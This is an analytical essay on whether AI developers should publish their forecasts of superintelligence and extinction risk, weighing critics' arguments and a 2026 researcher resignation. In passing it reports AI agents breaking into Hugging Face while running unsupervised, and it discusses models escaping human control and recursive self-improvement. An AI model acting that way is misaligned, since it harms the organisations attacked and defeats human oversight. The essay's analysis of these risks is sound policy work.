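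Demonstrations may well influence people more than predictions do. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post *Lying is cowardice not strategy* thought that leading figures began to take AI risk seriously when they saw impressive capabilities. Well-known scientists already knew the arguments before OpenAI showed them GPT. If demonstrations do more than arguments to make people fear AI, they probably also do more to make people want to build it.

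The evidence on state policy is even weaker. Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that China won't pause. This shows that the US government thinks about the race, but not that a company's forecast prompted it to. A proper test would check whether budgets changed after a forecast that came without a new product, and none of these writers offers one. Amodei himself thinks that powerful AI probably became inevitable once humanity had invented the transistor, and that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If he is right, quieter companies would hardly have slowed the race. Worry about racing gives companies a decent reason not to boast about when powerful AI will arrive, but little reason to keep quiet about its dangers.

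### False authority

Friends who hear an engineer put the chance of disaster at 20% will probably treat the number as a guess, but if the engineer's employer publishes it, people may assume that somebody calculated it. Amodei is aware of this problem, and wrote in January that he did not mean to communicate certainty "or even likelihood" about the dangers he described. But he also wrote that there was a very strong chance of powerful AI within the next few years, and readers are more likely to repeat that than the disclaimer.

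In 2023, the campaign group Control AI sent a truck around London's Parliament Square showing a video in which Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%. The caption introduced him as a government AI adviser who had made ChatGPT possible, but his reasoning was left out. The back of the truck carried an attack on responsible scaling policies, which he supported. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post thought the quotations were accurate but worried that viewers would assume Christiano agreed with the rest of the campaign.

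Caveats are just as easy to lose. The commenter who put the chance of doom at 35% described the numbers as "not well considered", but a newspaper could easily report the figure without that caveat.

A company can reduce the problem by publishing more. It could give the range of estimates among its staff, how it collected them and what would change them. It could also separate claims that people tend to confuse. In a footnote, for example, Amodei explained that he could expect AI to surpass everyone within one or two years and still allow one to five years for it to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs, because society takes time to adopt a technology.

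A company that publishes a date may also stand by it long after its staff stop believing it, because withdrawing it is embarrassing and, for a company that sells shares, may raise questions of legal liability. Regular, dated revisions would help. If companies stayed silent, the public would still give some predictions false authority, because it would rely on whichever executive had most recently given an interview.

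### Lost influence

Some campaigners make extreme demands to try to widen the Overton window, the range of ideas that people take seriously in politics, so that milder proposals seem moderate. In *tlevin's shortform*, a 2024 forum post on AI policy, tlevin warned that this often backfires. Policymakers have little time and rely on signs of credibility and consensus, so one wild proposal can make its author's allies look unreasonable too. Modest laws, by contrast, are hard to reverse, and each one leaves less to ask for next time. tlevin's example is the American farm lobby, which quietly makes friends with everybody and collects more than $10 billion in subsidies every year.

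Amodei thinks something similar happened with AI. In his view, some of the least sensible people dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, and their calls for extreme measures without enough evidence provoked a backlash and made the subject partisan. So he wanted limited rules first, while researchers looked for evidence that might justify stronger ones.

Two examples support saying less. The activists who adopted the slogan "Defund the Police" in 2020 hoped to make moderate reforms look centrist. According to *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, Republicans instead attached the slogan to Democrats who had never agreed with it, and it was unpopular even among Black voters who supported the underlying policies. In AI, tlevin regularly hears people cite "bombing datacenters", a phrase they associate with Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, as proof that those who fear AI want crazy things.

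Others who deal with Washington disagree. One person who replied to tlevin had asked some 20 to 40 policymakers what made meetings feel like a waste of time. None complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. The nearest complaint was about people who didn't understand why their proposal couldn't happen quickly. The poll was informal and the officials may have been polite, but tlevin had no systematic evidence either. Another person argued that big requests have an advantage because Congress now passes few bills, and those tend to be very large. This supports tlevin's opponents less than it seems to, because small proposals often become law as part of a large bill.

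Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, thinks the debate about respectability is misplaced. In his view, most policymakers and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, so somebody needs to tell them. Alfour designed ControlAI's campaign to do that, so he has a stake in this view.

tlevin's argument has much less force against publishing expectations than against making radical demands. tlevin thought it was great that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google to speak about the danger, and said the same of the 2023 extinction statement. In tlevin's view, these were very different from proposing that particular people take radical action.

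People can also ask for less than they want without being dishonest. A critic of Leahy and Alfour on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of someone who prefers a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it could pass. The campaigner is dishonest only if they conceal their preference for $20 elsewhere. Another critic, commenting on the LessWrong version of the post, said it was technically difficult to work out which kind of pause would be better than good scaling policies. People who don't call for "a pause" may therefore be unsure what to ask for, rather than hiding their views.

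Saying less is harder to defend when people replace their main worry with a more respectable one. Eli Tyre talked to people in AI policy while evaluating grants, and his impression was that many promote regulation by citing AI-designed bioweapons, a danger they believe in, while leaving out beliefs that would hurt their credibility. Tyre would call this a lie only if someone asked them directly about an AI takeover and they understated how large they believed the risk was. But the omission could still lead to the wrong law, because rules that stop terrorists from misusing a model may do nothing about a model that escapes human control.

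People on the cautious side sometimes admit this cost. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ describes once making much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, then becoming more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington. Yet the same piece also concedes that people who don't talk about their real concerns, in a tone that fits them, systematically mislead others about how worried they are.

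A strategy of small wins also needs time. tlevin thought five years would be enough to build on early successes, but made an exception for timelines of around three years. tlevin accepts that if there is no time to build, it is better to take even a 2% chance of getting the policy that would work. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one or two years away, well within tlevin's exception. He still called for limited rules and described substantially slowing AI as "fundamentally untenable". By the end of November he was asking Congress for a speed limit. He may have been consistent, since he had said in January that stronger evidence might justify stronger action, but on his own forecast he had left Congress very little time.

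Any such strategy also depends on predicting how people will react to a statement, and then how others will react to them. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* argues that hardly anyone can do this. Its main example is the effective altruism movement. Many of its members worried about extinction for years but talked publicly about milder problems. Then AI improved, outsiders started talking about extinction without careful preparation, and the movement found that its public position was vaguer than its private one. People who wait for a better moment can also wait forever, because they can always say it hasn't come yet.

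The same post grants that much of the movement's patient work to build credibility seems to have helped, and that negotiating with legislators may be different from writing for the public. Companies often negotiate with legislators, so they can reasonably choose which proposals to push and when. But that doesn't justify letting legislators misjudge how dangerous the companies think their technology is.

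### Security

Few people think developers should publish everything they know. Amodei says companies shouldn't have to disclose the technical steps in making biological weapons that their filters block, and notes that the transparency laws passed so far, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, allow for this. A company that described exactly which steps its model helps with would give attackers a guide.

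Competitors can use even vague information. If a rival is considering ten research directions and learns which one produced a new capability, it can drop the other nine. OpenAI took this kind of risk when it published its perplexity figures.

A forecast usually needs far less detail than this. A company could say that within a year it expects to have a model that can find serious flaws in most widely used software, without explaining how. Software makers would then know to start fixing their products. Thieves would also learn that the model was worth stealing, but the statement would be much less useful to them than the method.

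In his January essay, Amodei similarly shared his conclusion without disclosing the evidence. He wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously, and cited what he could see of the models due over the next few months. This is probably the right balance for security, but outsiders can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The company also decides for itself what counts as a dangerous secret, and information that would embarrass it can easily end up in the same category.

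### Fatalism

Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. If people think nothing can help, they won't try anything. Seth Herd, commenting on Leahy and Alfour's post, wrote that many serious AI safety researchers think humanity should shut AI development down but can't. They also think a failed attempt could make extinction more likely, for instance by pushing research underground or into countries with looser rules, so they don't know what to advocate. Herd still wanted them to say "obviously we should just not do it", but he pointed out that public speakers get few words and doubted that those should be the main ones.

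A single probability of catastrophe is especially likely to cause this confusion, because it doesn't tell people how much they can change. Suppose that a company publishes a figure of 50%. It might think that the risk is 50% whatever anyone does. Or it might think that the risk is 90% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act, and that they are equally likely to do either:

$$0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1=0.5.$$

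In the first case people might as well give up, but in the second they have strong reason to act. The company should publish both conditional figures. Amodei gives only the favourable one, in words rather than as a number.

He also offers no evidence that warnings about AI have made people passive, and one of his footnotes suggests the opposite. He writes there that the public seems very concerned about AI, and that its reaction gives him hope for a consensus on dealing with the risks, although it hasn't yet changed policy. The risk of fatalism is a reason to accompany a warning with something people can do. If a company can't think of anything, other people need to know that too, since they might have better ideas.

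### Telling governments and auditors in confidence

A developer could tell governments or outside auditors what it withholds from the public. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included reporting requirements, which tlevin saw as one of its main benefits. A government office would collect critical information about the most advanced models and explain it to the rest of the government. Its staff would gain experience, and later laws could expand its powers rather than create new ones. President Trump easily reversed this small gain by revoking the order in January 2025. Anthropic made a voluntary commitment of a similar kind in September 2026, when it promised to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees.

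Confidential disclosure avoids most of the security risk. Officials can see the test results behind a forecast while attackers and competitors can't, although each additional reader could leak them. It also reduces false authority, because an auditor can question the staff who made an estimate and learn how much they disagree.

Briefing governments in secret does less to prevent a race between them. Amodei imagines a national security adviser learning that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is about to appear, and thinks a competent report might call it the most serious threat in a century. A government that received such a report in secret might well decide to build the system first. Rivals who knew about the briefings but not their contents might assume the worst.

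Private briefings also don't address most of the arguments for public disclosure. A student choosing a degree learns nothing from a classified forecast, and citizens can't consent to a risk that only officials know about. Developers don't find out how worried their competitors are. An official who becomes convinced that a strict law is necessary may be unable to tell voters why.

A developer could meet some of these objections by publishing its general expectations and keeping only the sensitive evidence confidential. Auditors would then state publicly whether the evidence supports those expectations, and whether the developer had told them anything different in private.

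## The view that talk of superintelligence is marketing or error

A developer's stated expectations are worth knowing, for the public or for an auditor, only if the developer believes them and has good reason to. Some sceptics think executives don't believe their own warnings and issue them to sell products or shape regulation. Others think executives believe the warnings but are wrong. A third complaint is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI does now, which could be true even if the talk is sincere and correct. Critics often combine these claims, but the first two can't both be true of the same executive's warning, and the three lead to different conclusions about what developers should disclose.

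### Marketing

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York to discuss the scientific evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research rather than fight the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. AI executives, by contrast, announce that their products might one day wipe out civilisation instead of asking for more evidence of the harm those products do now. The article adds that even the nuclear industry never made such an announcement about its own products.

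Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies warned about the end of civilisation to escape regulation. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and rules on those would have cost the companies money. The warnings made these problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had made. In September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement that Altman and Amodei had signed, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she went on to push for a weaker AI Act. He sees a precedent in Elon Musk, who he says promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, in 2013 to stop a high-speed railway in California.

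People with quite different politics suspect that warnings about superintelligence serve the interests of those who issue them. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation. Newton (2026) takes the warnings seriously and discloses in *The AI safety vibe shift* that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but still calls AI companies flawed messengers because people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture.

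This shows that the companies had a motive, and perhaps that the warnings helped them, but not that they disbelieved the warnings. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked. He emphasizes that executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 didn't observe it. But someone who wanted every developer to stop could sincerely think that stopping alone would only give a rival the lead. He also offers no evidence that talk of extinction, rather than ordinary lobbying, changed von der Leyen's mind about the AI Act.

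If warnings of extinction helped sell AI, most companies that sell it would be expected to issue them, but for years most of the largest ones played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, said "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, compared AI to a microwave oven. The warnings came mainly from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are specialised laboratories. OpenAI also joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047, the California safety bill. This counts against the idea that its warnings were a bid for regulation, although a cynic could answer that OpenAI wanted only rules that suited it.

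This split is evidence against a plot by the whole industry, but we can infer less from it about the laboratories. A company that sells only AI gains more from persuading investors and recruits that AI is momentous than Microsoft or Amazon, which have other businesses to protect from alarmed regulators. So self-interest alone could have produced the split.

The split has also narrowed. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He may have seen new evidence, or Meta may have decided that such talk was now useful.

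Altman's record is just as hard to interpret. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI laboratory to advertise, so he probably meant it. By late 2023 he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. He may have changed his mind, or he may have raised the danger while it attracted money and staff and dropped it once OpenAI had products to sell. The second explanation doesn't fit very well with his return to the subject in November 2026, when OpenAI was a far bigger business.

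Cal Newport, a computer scientist and critic of the companies, provides better evidence that they are sincere. He wrote two angry essays in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning. In the second, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), he considered whether OpenAI's planned share sale explained its riskier experiments. He accepted that it might have contributed, but the more he talked to people connected with the companies, the more he thought that a real commitment to futurist ideas drove their behaviour.

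If talk of superintelligence were marketing, a law requiring companies to publish their estimates of the risk of human extinction would give them free advertising. An insincere company could choose whatever number sounded impressive. Regulators would do better to demand evidence that is harder to fake, such as test results, incident reports and forecasts that staff wrote for internal use before anyone expected them to be published.

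### Business as usual

Doubters also point to how the companies behave. They ask why OpenAI would bother with advertisements in ChatGPT, or Anthropic with listing its shares, if the companies expected superintelligence within a few years. A company about to transform the world economy, they argue, shouldn't need to worry about next year's sales.

Even a company that privately thinks only about superintelligence may need sales to build it. Training each new generation of models costs far more than the last, and a developer that spent only what it earned would lose to a rival that borrowed or sold shares. To raise money, the company has to show investors revenue, which is mostly how they judge companies. They may not believe an executive who promises that a future system will invent a hundred drugs, but they can check whether selling advertisements made money.

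It also has to allow for being wrong. Let $q$ be the chance, in the company's own view, that superintelligence arrives soon enough to make ordinary products irrelevant. Building those products costs $h$. If the company neglects them and superintelligence doesn't arrive, it loses $L$. It should build them when

$$(1-q)L>h.$$

A company that is 90% sure of superintelligence should still sell advertisements if it would lose \$50 billion by being unprepared for the alternative and preparing would cost \$2 billion. Its expected loss from neglecting ordinary products is 10% of \$50 billion, or \$5 billion, which is more than the cost of preparing. A company that gave superintelligence no chance would also sell advertisements, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from the companies' conduct about which of them expects superintelligence.

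Critics draw opposite conclusions from the same conduct. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, a column from September 2026, finds it hard to reconcile Anthropic's fear with its preparations for a share sale that could value it at \$2 trillion. It asks why an "intelligence explosion" would make anyone safer just because it began at Anthropic. Newport sees the AI race as the behaviour of true believers. The column's question is a good one about whether Anthropic's plan makes sense, but it doesn't show that the company is insincere, because people can sincerely follow a bad plan.

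A company's policy requests are a better test of its warnings than its products are, because investors don't force it to ask for weak laws. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* applied this test to Amodei's policy of transparency first and binding rules later. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and California didn't pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. The article asked why legislators would pass stricter rules in less than a year, as Amodei thought might be necessary, when that law had taken almost three. It called his approach "a negligently risky bet" given his own account of the danger. Amodei later asked for a speed limit, which narrowed the gap between his warnings and his policy requests, but the criticism was fair at the time and didn't depend on guessing his private beliefs.

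A developer that wants outsiders to believe its forecast could tell them which of its decisions depend on that forecast. For example, it could say which data centres it would cancel, or which safety teams it would shrink, if it expected powerful AI to take 20 years longer. If nothing would change, the forecast probably doesn't matter much to the company.

### A mistaken belief

The view that AI is a "normal technology" comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They expect AI to be transformative, but over decades.

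*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) is the latest full statement of the view. It is the transcript of a keynote Narayanan gave in Seoul in July, published in his newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Narayanan divides AI's effect on the economy into four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, some people start to use the products, and whole organisations and professions rearrange themselves around the technology. The last stage is by far the slowest. For example, when electricity arrived, factory owners gained little from swapping their steam engines for electric generators. It took about 40 years to work out that portable power allowed a completely different factory, built around the assembly line, with new kinds of training and new labour laws.

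He uses software to show why a large gain in ability can produce a much smaller gain in output. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for delivering it. If AI makes the coding $s$ times faster and changes nothing else, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3s}},$$

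which can never exceed 1.5, even if the coding takes no time at all. Narayanan thinks the other two thirds may actually grow as code gets cheaper. This helps explain how Claude can write more than 80% of Anthropic's code while the company still needs engineers.

Agents are also less reliable than their benchmark scores suggest. An agent that scores 70% might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, in which case a business can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing any task on each attempt. The second agent would succeed at a task ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, but the benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined gave both agents the same score. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, the team found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

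This argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone the release had won over to their view might not have understood it. They argue that the main delays come after a model is built, so how good new models are wouldn't prove or refute their view.

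Narayanan now also takes the companies' talk of recursive self-improvement seriously. He says his framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern of past technologies, and that self-improvement might do so. But he thinks people are wrong to treat self-improvement as a short step from AGI and superintelligence. An AI system that tested thousands of small changes to its own design would have improved itself, but it would be far from able to replace the world's AI researchers. Even a brilliant system would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years, and no intelligence can forecast the exact weather a year ahead.

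Narayanan's disagreement with the companies is therefore narrower than the slogan suggests. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk (2026), he called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad people were researching them. Mounk replied that a technology on the scale of electricity still sounded pretty abnormal. Some critics of the industry, including Watters (2026) in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, dislike the word "normal" for other reasons.

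An obvious weakness of the comparison with electricity is that electricity never did research. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) wrote that AI might soon be able to develop its own successor and so stop being just a tool. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark isn't a neutral judge, but the point doesn't rely on his authority. If AI can do much of the work of redesigning products and organisations, those stages might take much less than 40 years.

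Slow adoption also protects much better against mass unemployment than against an attack. Hospitals and law firms must change how they work before AI can transform them, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any organisation having to change first. Narayanan told Mounk that bottlenecks delay harms as well as benefits. That is true of harms that depend on widespread use, but less so of harms that a few copies of a model could cause from inside a laboratory.

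He has a stronger case when he says that AI is better at tasks whose answers people can check. In July he described AI as seemingly nowhere close to the great leaps of human creativity. Two months later, OpenAI announced its proof of a Millennium Prize problem. The proof makes his description look too confident, but mathematicians can check a proof, so it doesn't refute his broader point about tasks that are hard to check. The list of essays by Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 that reports that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. It describes its two case studies as early evidence, and they don't support a much stronger claim.

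Other versions of the argument are less careful. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that the prediction that AI will "destroy humanity" becomes much more plausible if changed to "save humanity". AI might design a deadly virus, but it might also design a vaccine against all such viruses. However, AI could be far more likely to save humanity than to destroy it and still have a 10% chance of destroying it. Some opponents of the argument are just as careless. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. People may well want that, but it has no bearing on whether AI will take decades to change the economy.

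Newport gives a more technical reason to think the companies are wrong. In his first essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he explains that an AI agent is an ordinary computer program that runs in a loop. The program sends a language model a goal and a description of the current situation, prompts it for the next step, carries out the reply and starts again. Millions of programmers use such agents without serious trouble. He thinks Hubinger was really worried about a small class of agents that developers equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running unsupervised for days. Such agents can do a lot of damage, but he doesn't believe they can become superintelligent.

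Newport's remedy is to stop building these agents, which he says would have essentially no effect on the companies' projected revenue. He gives no figures for this, and an agent that can work alone for days is valuable to any customer who wants to hand over a whole project. He also may have misread Hubinger, who said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, not just for controlling today's agents. Newport dismisses recursive self-improvement as a trope from the 1960s, but the idea's age doesn't show that it is wrong. His more substantial claim is that superintelligence would need many technical innovations that nobody has yet made. That may be right, but he doesn't name them in these short essays, so readers can't tell how close anyone is to making them.

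If the companies are wrong, they should describe their products as tools and say plainly how often those tools fail. They should also publish results on reliability, failures in real work and progress in automating research, so that outsiders can check whether the companies are right. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, so they would presumably see little use in an official percentage from Anthropic. But Narayanan would need the published results to know whether the break he allows for has begun.

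People also have reason to know what developers believe, even when they think those beliefs are false. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, yet he blames the pursuit of it for the Hugging Face attack. He compares OpenAI's experiment to sending untested self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest. He decided Congress might need to intervene partly because Anthropic's staff said openly what they expected. If they had described their work only as building useful software, he would have had less warning of the risks they were willing to take.

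### Distraction

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes and disputes this passage. The editors wanted serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. A commentary in The Wire Science argues that a hypothetical threat suits the companies, because drawing attention to it requires far less sacrifice than dealing with the harm they already do. Kayser-Bril says that American and European government documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 didn't mention the collapse of society, but that by 2023 the subject had reached the top of the European Commission.

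The best evidence on whether such talk changes what ordinary people worry about comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups only in their subject.

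Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential headlines on the average rating. Testing many hypotheses can produce significant results by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
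|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
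| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms would have fallen. The only rating that fell was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every group in the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

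This is good evidence against the idea that a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about Kayser-Bril's complaint, which concerns politicians. A legislative committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on discrimination, however worried its members are about both. Reading five headlines is also very different from hearing years of warnings from famous executives. Hoes was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

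Other research suggests that talking about extinction would be a poor way for a company to distract the public from AI's other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

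Even if warnings about superintelligence do take parliamentary time away from other business, withholding them wouldn't produce any information about present harms. A legislature could require developers to disclose their forecasts about superintelligence and, in the same report, how often their current products give dangerous medical advice, discriminate against job applicants or expose private data.

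## Whether public statements match what staff say in private

AI executives might exaggerate their fears in public to make a product sound powerful, or tone them down to sound reasonable. Outsiders rarely hear what people inside these companies tell each other. In September 2026, a researcher who had just left Anthropic described what staff there said in private, and three colleagues who stayed publicly agreed with much of what he wrote.

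### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, nearly all of it at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of what he posted. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

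He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public warnings are too mild, whereas sceptics who call such warnings marketing suspect that they are exaggerated.

Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first. This doesn't fit very well with his sentence about "the people building AI", because someone who hasn't taken in the danger can hardly be afraid of it. He probably meant a large share of senior staff, and more of them at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

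The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that the researcher did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. He objected that the work was inadequate given the pressure to race, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays an interview he gave to the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that he found Anthropic's efforts sincere. He also told the newspaper that many colleagues in the industry now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the approach of self-improving models.

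Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He rated the risk from present models as low, as Anthropic had in its latest risk report. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected.

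Hubinger agreed with Coxon but made a slightly different claim. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by about 2030 and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, but for the period to 2036, so he might think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. The estimate was also his own. When he wrote "we", he was speaking for colleagues, but nobody has published their estimates.

Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). According to Marks, researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. Joe Benton, also an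 Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Anthropic did not respond on the first day. A spokesperson then said the company had "always been transparent that AI will bring both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and supported a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together.

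The claim about transparency is largely fair, since Anthropic's leaders had been writing about these risks for years. But in the remarks City AM quoted, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed Hubinger's estimate or his statement that there was no plan. The phrase "unprecedented risks" could describe a 0.1% or a 30% chance of extinction. Anthropic also cited its responsible scaling policy as evidence of its caution, but The Next Web noted that the company had abandoned a unilateral commitment in that policy in February.

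In its June document, Anthropic had called alignment under full self-improvement the thing it was "least certain about". Hubinger said that the company had no plan for it. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first could easily assume that Anthropic had a plan and doubted whether it would work. Hubinger's statement is much more useful to a legislator, and people learned of it only because a colleague had resigned.

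### How the public reacted

By the time Coxon spoke to Axios on Wednesday, his post had more than 115 million views. Jan Leike's May 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI, which said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, about a million people saw his warning that the world was in peril.

Lichtenberg explains the difference mainly by timing. Opposition to data centres had become a large political issue by September, so many people were ready to hear bad news about AI companies. He also cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a belief seems more and more plausible just because people keep repeating it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of people who saw Coxon's post isn't evidence for or against his being right.

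Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a critic of AI regulation, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence. He acknowledged that some people read the news as "the end of humanity" and others as "marketing hype" ahead of the companies' share sales, but he thought governments should step in either way.

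Coxon had anticipated the second reaction, writing that this was not a marketing stunt. SiliconANGLE quotes the investor and researcher Azeem Azhar as saying that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk had better appear in its prospectus. A 26 October headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page suggests that it did, listing the end of humanity among the company's risk factors.

Several polls followed. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September. It found that 73% worried AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Slowing AI development would be a good thing according to 55%, while 13% thought it would be bad. The share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. If the August sample was about as large, chance could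 produce a difference of nearly four points, so the rise is poor evidence that Coxon or anyone else changed people's minds that month.

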